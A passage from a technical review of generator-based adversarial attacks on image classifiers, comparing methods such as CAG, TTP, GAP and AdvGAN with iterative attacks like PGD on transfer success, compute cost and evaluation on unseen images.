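| 8 (Yang) | ResNet-152 | 96.6% | 93.2% | 40.7% | 47.0% |

On the surrogate, the shared generators scored 0.4 to 3.4 percentage points lower than single-class ones. They did better on unseen models, but sharing is probably not the reason, because both papers also made other changes. CAG randomly drops parts of the perturbation during training, which raised its average transfer on CIFAR-10 from 83.8% to 89.2%. Yang's generator replaces clipping with tanh and smooths the perturbation during training, whereas CD-AP applies its smoothing only afterwards, if at all.

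The CAG row is also the more surprising one, since the shared network in it had learned all 1,000 classes. When Phan and colleagues drew targets from the full 1,000, it still scored 97.1% on the surrogates and 93.4% on unseen models. With 20 generators, Yang's method averaged only 29.1% on six unseen models over the 1,000 classes. (This is the figure in the paper's abstract, and it is easy to misread as the result of a single generator.)

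The gap between these two results is probably much larger than the gap between the methods, because CAG was tested on models closer to those it trained on. CAG trained on ResNet-18, VGG-11 and DenseNet-121 together, and its unseen models were ResNet-34, VGG-13 and DenseNet-169, each from the same family as one of the training models. Yang's method used one surrogate, Inception-v3, and three of its six victim models came from other families.

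The budgets aren't comparable either. Yang's is an L∞ limit of 16, while CAG fixes an L2 norm of 0.1 without giving a scale. Read literally, on pixels from 0 to 1, that norm would mean a typical change of 0.07 grey levels per value. This is far too little to explain the results, so the norm must be normalised in some way. The Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 needed 0.009 in the same units. Anyone considering CAG should measure its perturbations before trusting the 97%.

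Yang's own results are a better guide to the effect of adding classes, since the surrogate, the budget and the source of test images stay the same. The generator with 8 classes averaged 51.1% on the six unseen models, and the generators with 50 classes each averaged 29.1%. Part of this 22-point drop may come from harder targets, as the 8 classes were a fixed selection from earlier work. Han and colleagues trained one generator for all 1,000 classes in 2019 and, according to Yang and colleagues, also found that so many classes made transfer hard. A shared network therefore seems to lose little on the model it was trained against but a good deal on other models.

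### One generator per target, trained on examples of the class

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (TTP), kept one generator per class and changed what it learns to imitate. Their argument is that cross-entropy only pushes an image across the surrogate's class boundary, and other models draw that boundary elsewhere. TTP instead tries to make the surrogate respond to the perturbed image as it responds to real photographs of the target class. If $p$ is the surrogate's output for a perturbed image, turned into probabilities, and $q$ its output for a real target photograph, the main loss is

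$$D(p\,\|\,q)+D(q\,\|\,p), \qquad D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_j p_j\log\frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two outputs agree on every class.

Suppose a classifier gives a real photograph of a fire truck a probability of 0.80 for fire truck, 0.15 for tow truck and 0.05 for everything else. If it gives a perturbed image of a dog 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the cross-entropy is only 0.02, so a generator trained on plain cross-entropy would learn almost nothing more from that image. The TTP loss is still 0.48, mostly because the probability for tow truck is too low. To reduce it, the generator has to reproduce the class's whole distribution of probabilities, which other models are more likely to share.

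The loss also has a term that applies the same matching to rotated, cropped or recoloured copies of the source images. A final term compares similarities within a batch, so that the perturbed images resemble one another about as much as real photographs of the target class do. The loss does not require class scores, and TTP also works with a surrogate that learned its features without labels.

Naseer and colleagues tested ten target classes at ε = 16, attacking nearly all of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images for each. The averages below cover four unseen models.

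| Surrogate | PGD | DIM | GAP | TTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.5% | 12.4% | 64.2% | 79.7% |
| VGG-19 | 0.3% | 1.9% | 11.4% | 37.9% |

DIM is an iterative attack that randomly resizes and pads the image at each step. On the surrogate, all four methods succeeded on more than 93% of images, so they differed almost entirely in transfer. An ablation also supports the explanation. In a harder test, the matching loss alone more than doubled the transfer of generators trained with cross-entropy.

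Ten targets are a small sample, however. When Naseer and colleagues trained generators for 100 classes against ResNet-50, TTP's average on the same four models fell to 74.3% and GAP's to 52.6%. Each class still had its own generator, so sharing one between classes did not cause the drop. The ten original classes were easier than most, and results from only a few targets are likely to have a similar bias.

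TTP also uses about 1,300 example images per target and 20 passes over 50,000 source images, or a million image passes per class. Covering all 1,000 classes would take a billion image passes, while CAG's 20 passes over the ImageNet training set total about 26 million. It isn't clear that the extra training helps. When Yang and colleagues ran TTP on their 8 classes, it averaged 46.0% on unseen models, slightly less than their single shared generator.

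### Why a targeted perturbation transfers

Yang and colleagues stretched their perturbations to the full range of pixel values and fed them to classifiers without the original photographs. Three models not used in training gave the target class an average probability of between 0.35 and 0.46, compared with less than 0.01 for perturbations from an iterative attack with momentum. The generator had learned to produce patterns that other networks recognise as the target class, whereas the iterative attack's patterns were specific to its surrogate model.

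Drawing a recognisable object requires a large enough perturbation, so a smaller budget lowers the success rate. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Yang's success rate on ResNet-152 fell from 49.6% at ε = 16 to 16.3% at ε = 8. The choice of surrogate can matter even more. At ε = 10, a generator trained on VGG-16 to produce sea lions changed ResNet-152's prediction for 35% of images, but to sea lion for only 0.14%. When the generator was trained on ResNet-152 and tested on VGG-16, the sea lion rate was 30%.

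### Text, example images and a second surrogate

A class number doesn't describe what the class looks like, so a conditional generator has to learn that from the surrogate's gradients. More recent designs are meant to supply this information directly. *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (Fang and colleagues, 2024) conditions the generator on a text description of the class, encoded by CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Related classes therefore start with related codes, whereas CAG has to learn those relationships during training. Another design, which Wang and colleagues list as AIM, injects content from an example image of the target concept into the generator.

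M3D addresses overfitting to the surrogate. It trains the generator against two classifiers while reducing the largest disagreement between them, on the theory that a perturbation is more likely to work on a third model if different models agree on it. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, M3D performed much better than the other two targeted generators tested.

### Against 300 gradient steps

The generators' early lead came partly from comparisons with iterative attacks that were run for too few steps. Iterative attacks need many more steps to reach one chosen class than to leave the correct one, so Wang and colleagues allow 300 steps for targeted attacks and 10 for untargeted ones. Yang and colleagues gave the momentum attack 10 steps and DIM 20, too few for a serious comparison. They gave 300 to the Logit attack, which directly raises the target's raw score, but it still averaged only 3.2%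 on the models where their generator reached 51.1%.

Better iterative attacks have since closed the gap. The next table gives the average targeted success rate at ε = 16 in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, across its seven standard classifiers other than ResNet-50.

| Attack | Kind | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| L2T | Iterative | 77.6% |
| M3D | Generator | 61.9% |
| Everywhere | Iterative | 54.0% |
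| CFM | Iterative | 47.6% |
| TTP | Generator | 36.6% |
| AIM | Generator | 28.7% |
| Logit | Iterative | 14.6% |

Although L2T was designed for untargeted attacks, it beats M3D by almost 16 points. It searches for the most useful combination of image transformations at every step. M3D in turn beats Everywhere, which attacks many regions of the image at once, and CFM, which mixes in features from clean images. None of the seven succeeded on more than 0.2% of images against the benchmark's adversarially trained model, so a low targeted success rate on such a model doesn't distinguish a weak generator from a strong one.

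Wang and colleagues advise against comparing attacks of different kinds directly, and the generators' results are another reason for caution. In the benchmark, TTP scored 71.1% on ResNet-50, the usual surrogate, and 71.8% on VGG-16. In its original experiments, it scored 97.0% on the ResNet-50 it had trained against. The benchmark's generators may have been trained against a different model or other weights. If so, they were at a disadvantage against iterative attacks that used the ResNet-50 itself, including L2T, which fooled it every time.

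## When training a generator costs less than attacking each image

Xiao and colleagues timed how long three attacks took to generate 1,000 adversarial examples. AdvGAN took under 0.01 seconds, FGSM took 0.06 seconds, and an optimisation attack in the style of Carlini and Wagner took more than 3 hours. AdvGAN was therefore at least 6 times faster than FGSM and over a million times faster than the optimisation attack.

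Most users would instead be replacing an attack such as ten-step PGD, which takes about ten times as long as FGSM. That would be 0.6 seconds here, making the generator about 60 times faster. But the time saved is so small that, even if training the generator took only ten minutes, the user would have to attack about a million images to make up for it.

### Published timings

The other published figures also need reading together with the attack on the other side of the comparison.

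| Generator | Time per image | Compared with | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGAN | Under 0.01 ms | FGSM, 0.06 ms; optimisation attack, over 10 s | Not stated |
| CAG, CIFAR-10 | 0.14 ms | PGD, 78 ms; Carlini–Wagner, over 36 s | Tesla V100 |
| GAP, ImageNet | 0.28 ms | Carlini–Wagner, "several minutes" (not timed) | Titan Xp |
| GAP, 1024×512 street scenes | 336 ms | – | Titan Xp |
| PAR-AdvGAN, 299×299 | 3.0 ms at best | Gradient-based transfer attacks | RTX 6000 Ada |

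The claim that a generator is at least 500 times faster than PGD comes from the CAG row. Phan and colleagues attacked 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in 1.44 seconds with CAG and in 12 minutes 56 seconds with PGD, a ratio of 539. Differences in computation explain only part of that ratio. PGD ran for at most 50 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass through ResNet-18, or about 100 passes. CAG needs one pass through the same ResNet-18 for its class activation map, plus a pass through its U-Net. CAG therefore needs at most 100 times less computation, or perhaps 150 times less if the PGD code ran an extra pass at each step to check for success. The rest of the gap must come from how Phan and colleagues ran or timed the code. PGD may have worked in smaller batches, or the 1.44 seconds may exclude the time spent computing the maps.

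*PAR-AdvGAN* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) runs its generator several times per image, each time giving it the original and the latest adversarial image. It still reaches up to 335.5 images per second, faster than the gradient-based transfer attacks tested. Generators were also the fastest attacks in *GENADA* (2026), which works on time series.

An attack that uses a generative model can still be slow. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) encodes each image with a pretrained network and then optimises the code iteratively. It is slow because it decodes the image at every step. Attacks based on diffusion models were even slower.

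### Checking the 0.28 milliseconds

The two GAP timings are hard to reconcile. Poursaeed and colleagues measured both on Titan Xp cards, but their ResNet generator took 1,200 times as long on a street scene as on an ImageNet image, and they do not explain the difference. A 1024×512 street scene has only about six times as many pixels as the 299×299 images that Inception-v3 takes, and the work in a convolutional network grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels.

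The number of operations suggests that the short time is the wrong one. A ResNet generator usually doubles the number of filters at each of two downsampling layers. Assuming that layout, a generator with six residual blocks and 50 filters in the first layer needs about 30 billion multiply-adds, or 60 billion floating-point operations, for a 299×299 image. A Titan Xp can do about 12 trillion floating-point operations per second, so one card would need about 5 ms even at its theoretical peak. Some convolution algorithms save up to three quarters of the multiplications, but the image would still take more than 1 ms.

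The 336 ms for a street scene is much more believable, since the same network would need at least 28 ms at the card's peak speed, and ordinary code often runs far below that. Scaling 336 ms by the number of pixels gives 57 ms for an ImageNet image, about 200 times the published figure. Splitting the work among cards could explain the difference only with a great many cards. It is more likely, though not certain, that the timer stopped too early, so anyone relying on the published figure should measure it again.

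### Timing an attack on a GPU

It is easy to stop the timer too early, because a program queues operations on the GPU and continues without waiting for them to finish. A timer stopped right after the generator is called may measure only the time taken to queue the work. PGD timings can have the same error, but any step in the PGD loop that copies a result back to the CPU, such as a check for success, forces the program to wait. The error can therefore make the generator look faster than it is without doing the same for PGD.

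```
run the attack on 10 batches            # warm-up, not timed
synchronise                             # wait for the GPU to finish
start = clock()
repeat 100 times:
    x_adv = attack(x)                   # includes clipping
synchronise
time per image = (clock() - start) / (100 * batch size)
```

The warm-up matters because the first few batches include one-time setup work, such as allocating memory and choosing convolution algorithms. Both attacks should run at the same batch size and numerical precision, and the generator should be in evaluation mode with gradients switched off. If the attacks have different memory needs, timing each at the batch size that suits it best is also fair, as long as both sizes are reported.

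Batch size can change the training time by a factor of two. In one measurement on an RTX A6000, a training step for BIA, a generator that Wu and colleagues used as a baseline, took 32.7 ms with a single image. At that rate, 1.2 million images would take almost 11 hours. The actual training run, with batches of 48, took 5 hours.

*Latent Transfer Attack* is a good example of reporting. It gives the GPU (a V100 with 32 GB), the batch size (1), the surrogate (ResNet-50), the number of images (100), and both the mean and standard deviation. For an iterative attack, readers also need to know the number of steps and restarts, and whether the attack stops once it has fooled the classifier.

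### The break-even number of images

Counting network passes gives a reasonable estimate of whether training a generator is worthwhile, which timings from different GPUs can't settle. Let one forward pass of one image through the classifier take 1 unit of compute. A backward pass that only needs the gradient with respect to the pixels takes about the same, so a PGD step takes 2 units and a $K$-step attack takes $2K$. Let a forward pass through the generator take $g$ units.

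Training costs more per image than attacking:

- The generator's forward pass costs $g$, and its backward pass about $2g$, because it needs gradients for the weights as well as for the layers' outputs.
- The perturbed image goes forward and backward through the frozen classifier, for 2 units.
- The clean image goes forward through the classifier, for 1 unit. Losses that compare the clean and perturbed outputs need this pass, as does the ATN loss. GAP's loss on the true label doesn't.

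This adds up to $3g+3$ units per training image. Take a single pass over 1.2 million images, roughly the size of ImageNet's training set. After $N$ attacks, the generator has cost $1.2\text{ million}\times(3g+3) + Ng$ units and PGD has cost $2KN$. The two are equal when

$$N = \frac{1.2\text{ million}\times(3g+3)}{2K-g}.$$

Suppose the generator takes as much compute as the classifier, so $g=1$. Training and running it then takes less total compute than 10-step PGD after about 379,000 images, and less than 100-step PGD after about 36,000. With $g=5$, these thresholds rise to 1.44 million and 111,000. If $g$ is $2K$ or more, the generator always takes more total compute than PGD.

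The published timings don't give a usable $g$ for large photographs. AdvGAN's figures imply a value below about one third, since FGSM takes 2 units, but Xiao and colleagues don't say which images they timed. We can instead estimate $g$ by counting operations. The usual ResNet generator, with 64 filters in the first layer and six residual blocks, uses about 27 billion multiply-adds for a 224×224 image. ResNet-50 uses 4.1 billion, so $g$ is about 6.5. The table gives the break-even number for four common classifiers.

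| Classifier | Estimated $g$ | 10 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 1.7 | 531,000 | 49,000 | 16,000 |
| ResNet-152 | 2.3 | 671,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.5 | 2.0 million | 140,000 | 45,000 |
| Inception-v3 (299×299) | 8.4 | 2.9 million | 177,000 | 57,000 |

These values of $g$ are estimates. Some layers run closer to the card's peak speed than others, so it is more accurate to measure $g$ by timing one forward pass through each network and taking the ratio.

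The generator is often larger than the network it attacks. By these counts, one generator pass against ResNet-50 takes about as much computation as three PGD steps, and FGSM is about three times faster than the generator, so the generator does not have the speed advantage over FGSM that Baluja and Fischer described. Wu and colleagues, who use the same type of generator, claim only that it is about as fast as iterative attacks at attack time, if not faster.

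About 22 of the generator's 27 billion operations are in the twelve convolutions of its residual blocks. Halving the number of filters throughout would cut those 22 billion operations to about a quarter. GAP's version with 50 filters already brings $g$ for ResNet-50 down to 4, but a smaller generator may not be as strong.

For a single evaluation on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the formula implies that training a generator takes as much compute as an iterative attack of about 100 steps per image against VGG-16, or 270 against ResNet-50. PGD is therefore the better choice for a user who needs only 10 or 20 steps. Compared with running the Carlini–Wagner attack at 200,000 steps per image, training a generator for ResNet-50 would save compute after about 70 images, which is why generators look so impressive in comparisons with that attack.

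$K$ often needs two adjustments. Some attacks built for transfer compute several gradients per step, which raises $K$. SI-NI-FGSM, for example, usually averages the gradient over five rescaled copies of the image, so ten of its steps count as 50. PGD can stop as soon as the classifier gets the image wrong, which lowers $K$. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, FGSM made ResNet-50 misclassify about half of the images in a single step, so PGD's average number of steps on an undefended model may be far below the maximum.

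A fair comparison sets $K$ to the smallest number of steps at which PGD fools as many images as the generator does, rather than the number a paper happened to use. If five steps are enough, the break-even number of images for ResNet-50 rises to 7.7 million.

### Training time and tuning

Wu and colleagues report that training takes about 4 hours on one RTX 4090 for a pass over ImageNet. Their slowest version, which trains against two vision transformers and cuts the image into nearly four times as many overlapping patches, takes up to about 25 hours. Spread over 50,000 validation images, 4 hours of training adds 0.29 seconds per image, so the generator saves time only if PGD takes over 0.29 seconds longer per image than the generator does.

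CAG trained for much longer, making 500 passes over CIFAR-10, or 25 million images. With $g=1$ and 50-step PGD, it would save compute overall only after about 1.5 million attacks, even though it is hundreds of times faster at attack time. Attacking all 10,000 test images once for each of the nine wrong classes takes only 90,000 attacks. On ImageNet, the same approach can spread its training compute over more attacks, because 50,000 validation images and 999 wrong classes make about 50 million pairs. A generator with a fixed target class has to make up for its training compute through attacks aimed at that class alone.

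Baluja and Fischer stopped training after 128,000 images, a tenth of a pass through the training set. If that much training is enough, the break-even number in the illustration with $g=1$ falls from 379,000 to about 40,000 for 10 steps, and from 36,000 to about 3,900 for 100. Anyone who copies this schedule would need to check whether the success rate is still rising when training stops.

Papers usually report the compute used for the final training run, but the tuning runs before it count too. Baluja and Fischer chose the learning rate and loss weights through grid searches, with 32,000 images per run. Four of those runs took as much compute as one final run. Trying ten settings at full length before choosing one multiplies the number of images needed to break even by ten. PGD has settings to tune too, but a user can test a step size on a few hundred images in minutes.

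### Reusing a generator

A user who downloads trained weights skips training, so the generator saves time from the first image if $g$ is less than $2K$. Downloaded weights suit a transfer test from a standard surrogate such as VGG-16. A white-box test of the user's own model still needs a training run, possibly even when that model differs from the surrogate only in its weights.

This makes a generator a poor fit for comparing many classifiers in white-box tests. Testing 20 models on 10,000 images each involves 200,000 attacks, which sounds like enough to justify training. But it takes 20 generators, and each one has only 10,000 images over which to recover its cost. (Adversarial training is a harder case again, because the classifier changes throughout.)

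Poursaeed and colleagues partly avoid this by training one generator against several classifiers and summing their losses. With $m$ classifiers, each training image takes $3g+3m$ units instead of $m(3g+3)$. For five models the size of ResNet-50, that is about 35 units instead of 113. Joint training produced somewhat weaker attacks in their experiments with universal perturbations, with fooling rates of 90.5% on VGG-16 and 90.1% on VGG-19, compared with 93.9% and 94.9% for separate training.

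### Memory and latency

A generator needs less memory than PGD at attack time. PGD has to keep the classifier's intermediate results for the backward pass, while a generator can discard each layer's output once no later layer needs it. This allows larger batches on the same GPU. Memory can still run short at high resolutions, because the generator's first layer produces 64 full-size feature maps. In 32-bit precision, these take up 13 MB for a 224×224 image and 134 MB for a 1024×512 one. The generator loses this advantage during training, when the GPU has to hold the intermediate results of both networks.

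Sometimes the delay for each image matters more than the total computing time. A researcher who perturbs camera frames as they arrive can train a generator overnight but can't take a second to perturb each frame. Training time can then be ignored, and the generator is worth using whenever it is faster than the shortest iterative attack that works well enough. The generator may still be too slow, since on street scenes GAP's ResNet generator handles 3 frames per second and its U-Net between 7 and 8.

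Images per second can be misleading here because a large batch raises that number but delays each result until the whole batch is finished. For example, if Zhang and colleagues had reached their 335.5 images per second with batches of 64, each batch would have taken about 190 ms. For a user with a time limit per frame, the time measured at a batch size of 1 is more useful.

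## Testing attack strength on images the generator has not seen

The number of PGD steps a generator can replace depends on how strong its attacks are. Its success on the training images is a poor measure of that strength, because training fitted its weights to those images. A better test uses new images but keeps the classifier the generator was trained against, so a change of classifier can't explain a weak result.

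### The ceiling on the average loss

For an image $x$, let $M(x)$ be the highest loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause. The generator's average loss can't exceed the average of $M(x)$, because its own perturbations are within the budget. It reaches this limit only if it outputs a best possible perturbation for almost every image. The success rate is limited in the same way, since the generator can't fool the classifier on an image if no perturbation within the budget can.

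Nobody can compute $M(x)$ exactly for a large network, so testers use PGD's loss instead. PGD's perturbation is also within the budget, so its loss is at most $M(x)$. Subtracting the generator's average loss from PGD's therefore gives a lower bound on the amortisation gap. The difference is negative if PGD does worse on average than the generator.

PGD can miss many adversarial examples on defended classifiers. *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals* (2019) describes an attack that combines gradients with an analysis of how the network behaves over a region around the image. On three adversarially trained MNIST classifiers, the attack found on average 47% more adversarial examples than PGD.

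One attack can also produce a higher loss than another but a lower success rate. Suppose PGD lowers the true class's probability to 0.35 and leaves two other classes at 0.33 and 0.32. The generator leaves the true class at 0.40 but raises one wrong class to 0.45. PGD produces the higher loss (1.05 against 0.92), but only the generator changes the prediction. A test should report both loss and success rate.

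### Capacity, training and unfamiliar images

A generator can fall short because its network is too limited, because training didn't find good weights, or because what it learned doesn't carry over to new images. Let $\bar M$ and $\bar L$ be averages of the highest possible loss and the generator's loss, let $\hat\theta$ be the trained weights, and let $A=\bar M-\bar L(\hat\theta)$ be the gap. Then

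$$A_{\text{new}}=\underbrace{\bar M_{\text{train}}-\max_\theta \bar L_{\text{train}}(\theta)}_{\text{capacity}}+\underbrace{\max_\theta \bar L_{\text{train}}(\theta)-\bar L_{\text{train}}(\hat\theta)}_{\text{training}}+\underbrace{A_{\text{new}}-A_{\text{train}}}_{\text{generalisation}}.$$

The capacity term is the shortfall in loss that would remain even with this architecture's best weights. The training term is the further shortfall that arises because the optimiser stopped at worse weights. Together they make up the gap on the training images, and the generalisation term is how much that gap grows on new images.

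The tester has to run PGD on both sets of images to measure this growth, as an invented example shows.

| Average loss | Training images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 9.0 | 9.6 |
| Generator | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| Measured gap | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The generator's loss falls by only 0.4 on new images, but the gap grows by 1.0 because the new images are easier to attack. This can easily happen in practice because generators for ImageNet classifiers usually train on the same photographs as the classifier, and a classifier tends to be more confident about images it was trained on.

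Capacity and training are harder to separate, since nobody knows the best weights. If longer training or a different learning rate shrinks the gap on the training images, training was at fault. If only a different architecture helps, capacity is the likelier cause. (A user can also recover some of the loss by adding a few gradient steps to the generator's output.)

### A U-Net that could not keep up with PGD

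In *ReFace*, Hussain, Huster and colleagues (2022) trained ATNs to attack face recognition networks, which turn a face into a vector so that two pictures of the same person get similar vectors. The ATNs were trained to alter a picture so that its vector moved as far as possible from the original's. The researchers trained them on one half of a validation set and tested them on the other, with no person in both halves.

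The comparison with 30-step PGD used 10,000 test images and omitted a loss term that had made the perturbations less visible. Both attacks then had the same objective and L∞ limit. A plain U-Net was a much weaker attack than PGD, even on its training images.

A large gap on the training images rules out unfamiliar faces as the main explanation. Hussain and colleagues concluded that the U-Net was underfitting, because a network that closely imitated 30-step PGD would have had a better training loss. Making the U-Net deeper or wider brought small gains that soon tapered off.

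Every layer of the plain U-Net changes the resolution, so its deepest layers receive only a very coarse version of the image. Hussain and colleagues got much better results by replacing single layers with groups of residual blocks, which let the network do more processing at each resolution. After they searched for a good arrangement, the new generator came close to 30-step PGD on the model it was trained against.

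This is good evidence that the architecture mattered, though residual blocks also make networks easier to train, so capacity may not explain all of the improvement. It also shows that one weak generator doesn't mean generators are weak in general. If a U-Net falls short on its own training images, it makes sense to try a different architecture before collecting more data.

### Fooling rates on ImageNet

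Poursaeed and colleagues tested their untargeted, image-dependent generators on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table gives the fooling rate (the share of images whose predicted class changed), with the classifier's remaining accuracy in brackets.

| Classifier | ε = 7 | ε = 10 | ε = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 66.9% (30.0%) | 80.8% (17.7%) | 88.5% (10.6%) |
| VGG-19 | 68.4% (28.8%) | 84.1% (14.6%) | 90.7% (8.6%) |
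| Inception-v3 | 85.3% (13.7%) | 98.3% (1.7%) | 99.5% (0.5%) |

Sampling error is tiny with this many images. At a fooling rate of 80.8%, the 95% margin of error is about 0.35 percentage points, compared with about 2.4 for 1,000 images.

The fooling rate makes the attack on VGG-16 look somewhat stronger than it is. The commonly used VGG-16 weights classify about 72% of clean validation images correctly. If the attack leaves 17.7% correct at ε = 10, it has fooled the classifier on only about 75% of the images it originally got right. The fooling rate is higher because it also includes images that were already misclassified, and nearly all of those changed to a different class, presumably because the classifier was less sure of them.

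These tables don't include PGD, so the amortisation gap can only be estimated roughly from other results. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, ten-step I-FGSM fooled ResNet-50 almost every time at ε = 16. If PGD does nearly as well against VGG-16 at ε = 10, the generator's success rate is about 20 percentage points lower than PGD's there, and only slightly lower against Inception-v3. Differences between attacks are harder to detect at ε = 13, the largest budget, because a perturbation well short of the best one can still succeed.

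### More training images, and different ones

Evidence on the size of the training set comes mainly from a related kind of generator, which turns random numbers into universal perturbations. In *NAG*, Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017) trained such a generator to attack ResNet-152 and measured how its fooling rate changed with the number of training images.

| Training images | Fooling rate |
|---|---|
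| 1,000 | 61.5% |
| 2,000 | 73.2% |
| 4,000 | 78.2% |
| 10,000 | 87.2% |
| 50,000 | 91.2% |

Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 images raised the fooling rate by almost 26 percentage points, while going from 10,000 to 50,000 added only 4. Mopuri and colleagues attribute the improvement to better modelling with more data, but the number of training steps may also have contributed. They allowed at most 100 passes over the training set, so with batches of 32 the generator could receive about 3,000 updates with 1,000 images and about 156,000 with 50,000. Fooling rates on the training images would show whether the smallest run generalised badly or stopped too early.

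A generator that adapts its output to each image has more to learn than one that makes universal patterns, so it might need more images than this. A small subset can still be useful for comparing designs. In *NAT*, 512 trial generators each trained on 3.12% of ImageNet, about 40,000 images, and only the best 40 went on to full training.

Attack strength is harder to judge when the new images are of a different kind from the training images. In one of *NAT*'s experiments, a GAP generator trained on ImageNet cut the average accuracy of nine classifiers of birds, aircraft and cars from 90.8% to 69.8%. But these classifiers also differed from the model the generator was trained against, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the images.

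A cleaner test would keep the same classifier and change only the photographs, for example by using another camera, darker scenes or heavier compression. It should also run PGD on the same photographs, because a classifier often becomes less accurate on unusual images. The generator's success rate could therefore rise even if PGD's rises more.

### When every image gets the same pattern

A generator can do well on new images even if its perturbations depend little on the image. Baluja and Fischer found that their largest perturbation network, with "soccer ball" as the target class, added a faint piece of a soccer ball to the lower-left corner of every photograph. Poursaeed and colleagues say that their untargeted generators converged to simple patterns that changed the prediction for most images, although the patterns also contained features of the input.

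*NAT* reports that LTP and BIA, two generators trained to disturb a classifier's internal features, added much the same circular texture to different photographs. In the VGG-16 layer that LTP attacked, 424 of the 512 channels (83%) hardly changed. The eight channels that changed most all responded to circular textures.

A two-pixel example shows why training favours a shared pattern. Two images have the loss gradients below, the perturbation budget is 10, and the loss is treated as linear.

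| | Image A | Image B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient per grey level | (0.05, 0.02) | (0.04, −0.03) | (0.045, −0.005) |
| Rise in loss with its own best perturbation | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Rise in loss with the shared pattern (+10, −10) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Brightening the first pixel strengthens the attack on both images, so their training signals for that pixel add up. Their signals for the second pixel point in opposite directions and largely cancel out unless the generator learns to tell the two images apart. The shared pattern is much easier to learn and already achieves 0.5 of the possible 0.7, so adapting the perturbation to each image adds only the remaining 0.2.

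GAP's results show how large this reward can be. The next table compares its universal perturbations with its image-dependent ones at ε = 10.

| Attack | Universal | Image-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, untargeted | 83.7% | 80.8% |
| VGG-19, untargeted | 80.1% | 84.1% |
| Inception-v3, untargeted | 82.7% | 98.3% |
| Inception-v3, targeted, average of ten classes | 52.0% | 89.1% |
| Street-scene segmentation, targeted | 92.1% | 96.3% |

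Generating a perturbation from each image worked much better than using a fixed pattern on Inception-v3, especially in the targeted attack. On VGG-16, the fixed pattern did 2.9 points better.

In principle, an image-dependent generator should do at least as well as the universal pattern, because it could ignore the image and output that pattern. But a convolutional network can't easily do this. It applies the same filters everywhere, so without using variation in the input it produces almost the same values at every position, except near the borders. GAP's universal generator can build a varied pattern from its random input, whereas the image-dependent generator has only the photograph. Poor training could also explain the result, but in either case running the VGG-16 generator on each image gave no advantage over the universal pattern.

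A universal perturbation is a necessary baseline, because adding a stored pattern takes almost no time and a generator is only worth using if it does better. A collapsed generator, which produces nearly the same pattern for every image, is also a narrow test of a classifier because it probes the same weakness each time.

### The swap test

The descriptions of collapse above come largely from looking at example images. A tester can measure collapse by adding the perturbation generated for one image to a different image and checking how often the attack still works.

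```
x, y  = new images that the classifier gets right, in random order
delta = G(x)                      # after the budget limit, before clipping to 0-255
own     = success_rate(clip(x + delta, 0, 255), y)
swapped = success_rate(clip(x + roll(delta, 1), 0, 255), y)
```

`roll` passes each perturbation on to the next image, so no image keeps its own. The random order matters because test sets often store images of one class together, and a perturbation may work on other images of the same class. The code has to save the perturbation before the final clip to 0–255. Otherwise, clipping in a white area of image A would remove part of the perturbation that image B should receive.

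Suppose a generator succeeds on 80% of images with their own perturbations. If it succeeds on 78% after the perturbations are swapped between images, tailoring the perturbation to the image adds about 2 points. If success drops to 30%, most of the attack's strength depends on that tailoring. Random noise of ±ε is a useful third condition because some predictions change under almost any disturbance.

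A high success rate after the swap doesn't prove that all the perturbations are alike. The *NAG* generator produces visibly different patterns, each of which works on most images. During training, Mopuri and colleagues shuffle the perturbations within each batch and reward the generator when an image's original and reassigned perturbations lead to different classifier outputs. A tester should therefore also compute the average similarity between perturbations, for example their cosine similarity.

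| Success after the swap | Similarity | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | One universal pattern |
| High | Low | Several patterns, each effective on most images |
| Low | Low | Perturbations fitted to each image |
| Low | High | A shared pattern whose small variations do the work |

In the first case, the user can average the perturbations, scale the result back up to the budget and test it as a single pattern for all images. If the fixed pattern works as well as the generator, the generator is unnecessary.

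### AdvGAN against defended classifiers

Xiao and colleagues tested AdvGAN against several adversarially trained classifiers, assuming the attacker doesn't know about the defence. They generated each attack's perturbations on an undefended classifier, then tested them on a defended version with the same architecture. These are the success rates against classifiers trained on PGD examples.

| Classifier | FGSM | Optimisation attack | AdvGAN |
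|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 4.4% | 3.0% | 5.6% |
| MNIST, model B | 9.0% | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| MNIST, model C | 1.6% | 1.9% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 22.8% | 21.4% | 29.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 14.9% | 13.9% | 20.8% |

AdvGAN had the highest success rate in four of these five rows and in all ten rows for two simpler forms of adversarial training. Even so, it lost most of the strength it had against undefended models such as the Wide ResNet, which it fooled 99.3% of the time.

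The baselines were also weak. The optimisation attack ran with $\kappa=0$, so its examples only narrowly fooled the undefended classifier and may not fool a different one. The table has no PGD column. Some of the CIFAR-10 successes may not be due to the attacks, because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, and a defended network may misclassify 10% to 20% of them. If the table counts those errors as successes, they could make up much of every figure in its last two rows.

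Xiao and colleagues state that their threat model is weaker than one in which the attacker knows about the defence. Such an attacker would train the generator against the defended classifier or run PGD on it directly.

### The MNIST Challenge

The MNIST Challenge allows a more demanding comparison. In 2017, Mądry's group invited researchers to attack its adversarially trained digit classifiers. The score is the classifier's accuracy under attack, so a lower score means a stronger attack. Xiao and colleagues report that white-box attacks on the public network reduced its accuracy to 88.93% with AdvGAN and 93.66% with PGD. On the 10,000 MNIST test images, the network therefore made 1,107 errors under AdvGAN and 634 under PGD.

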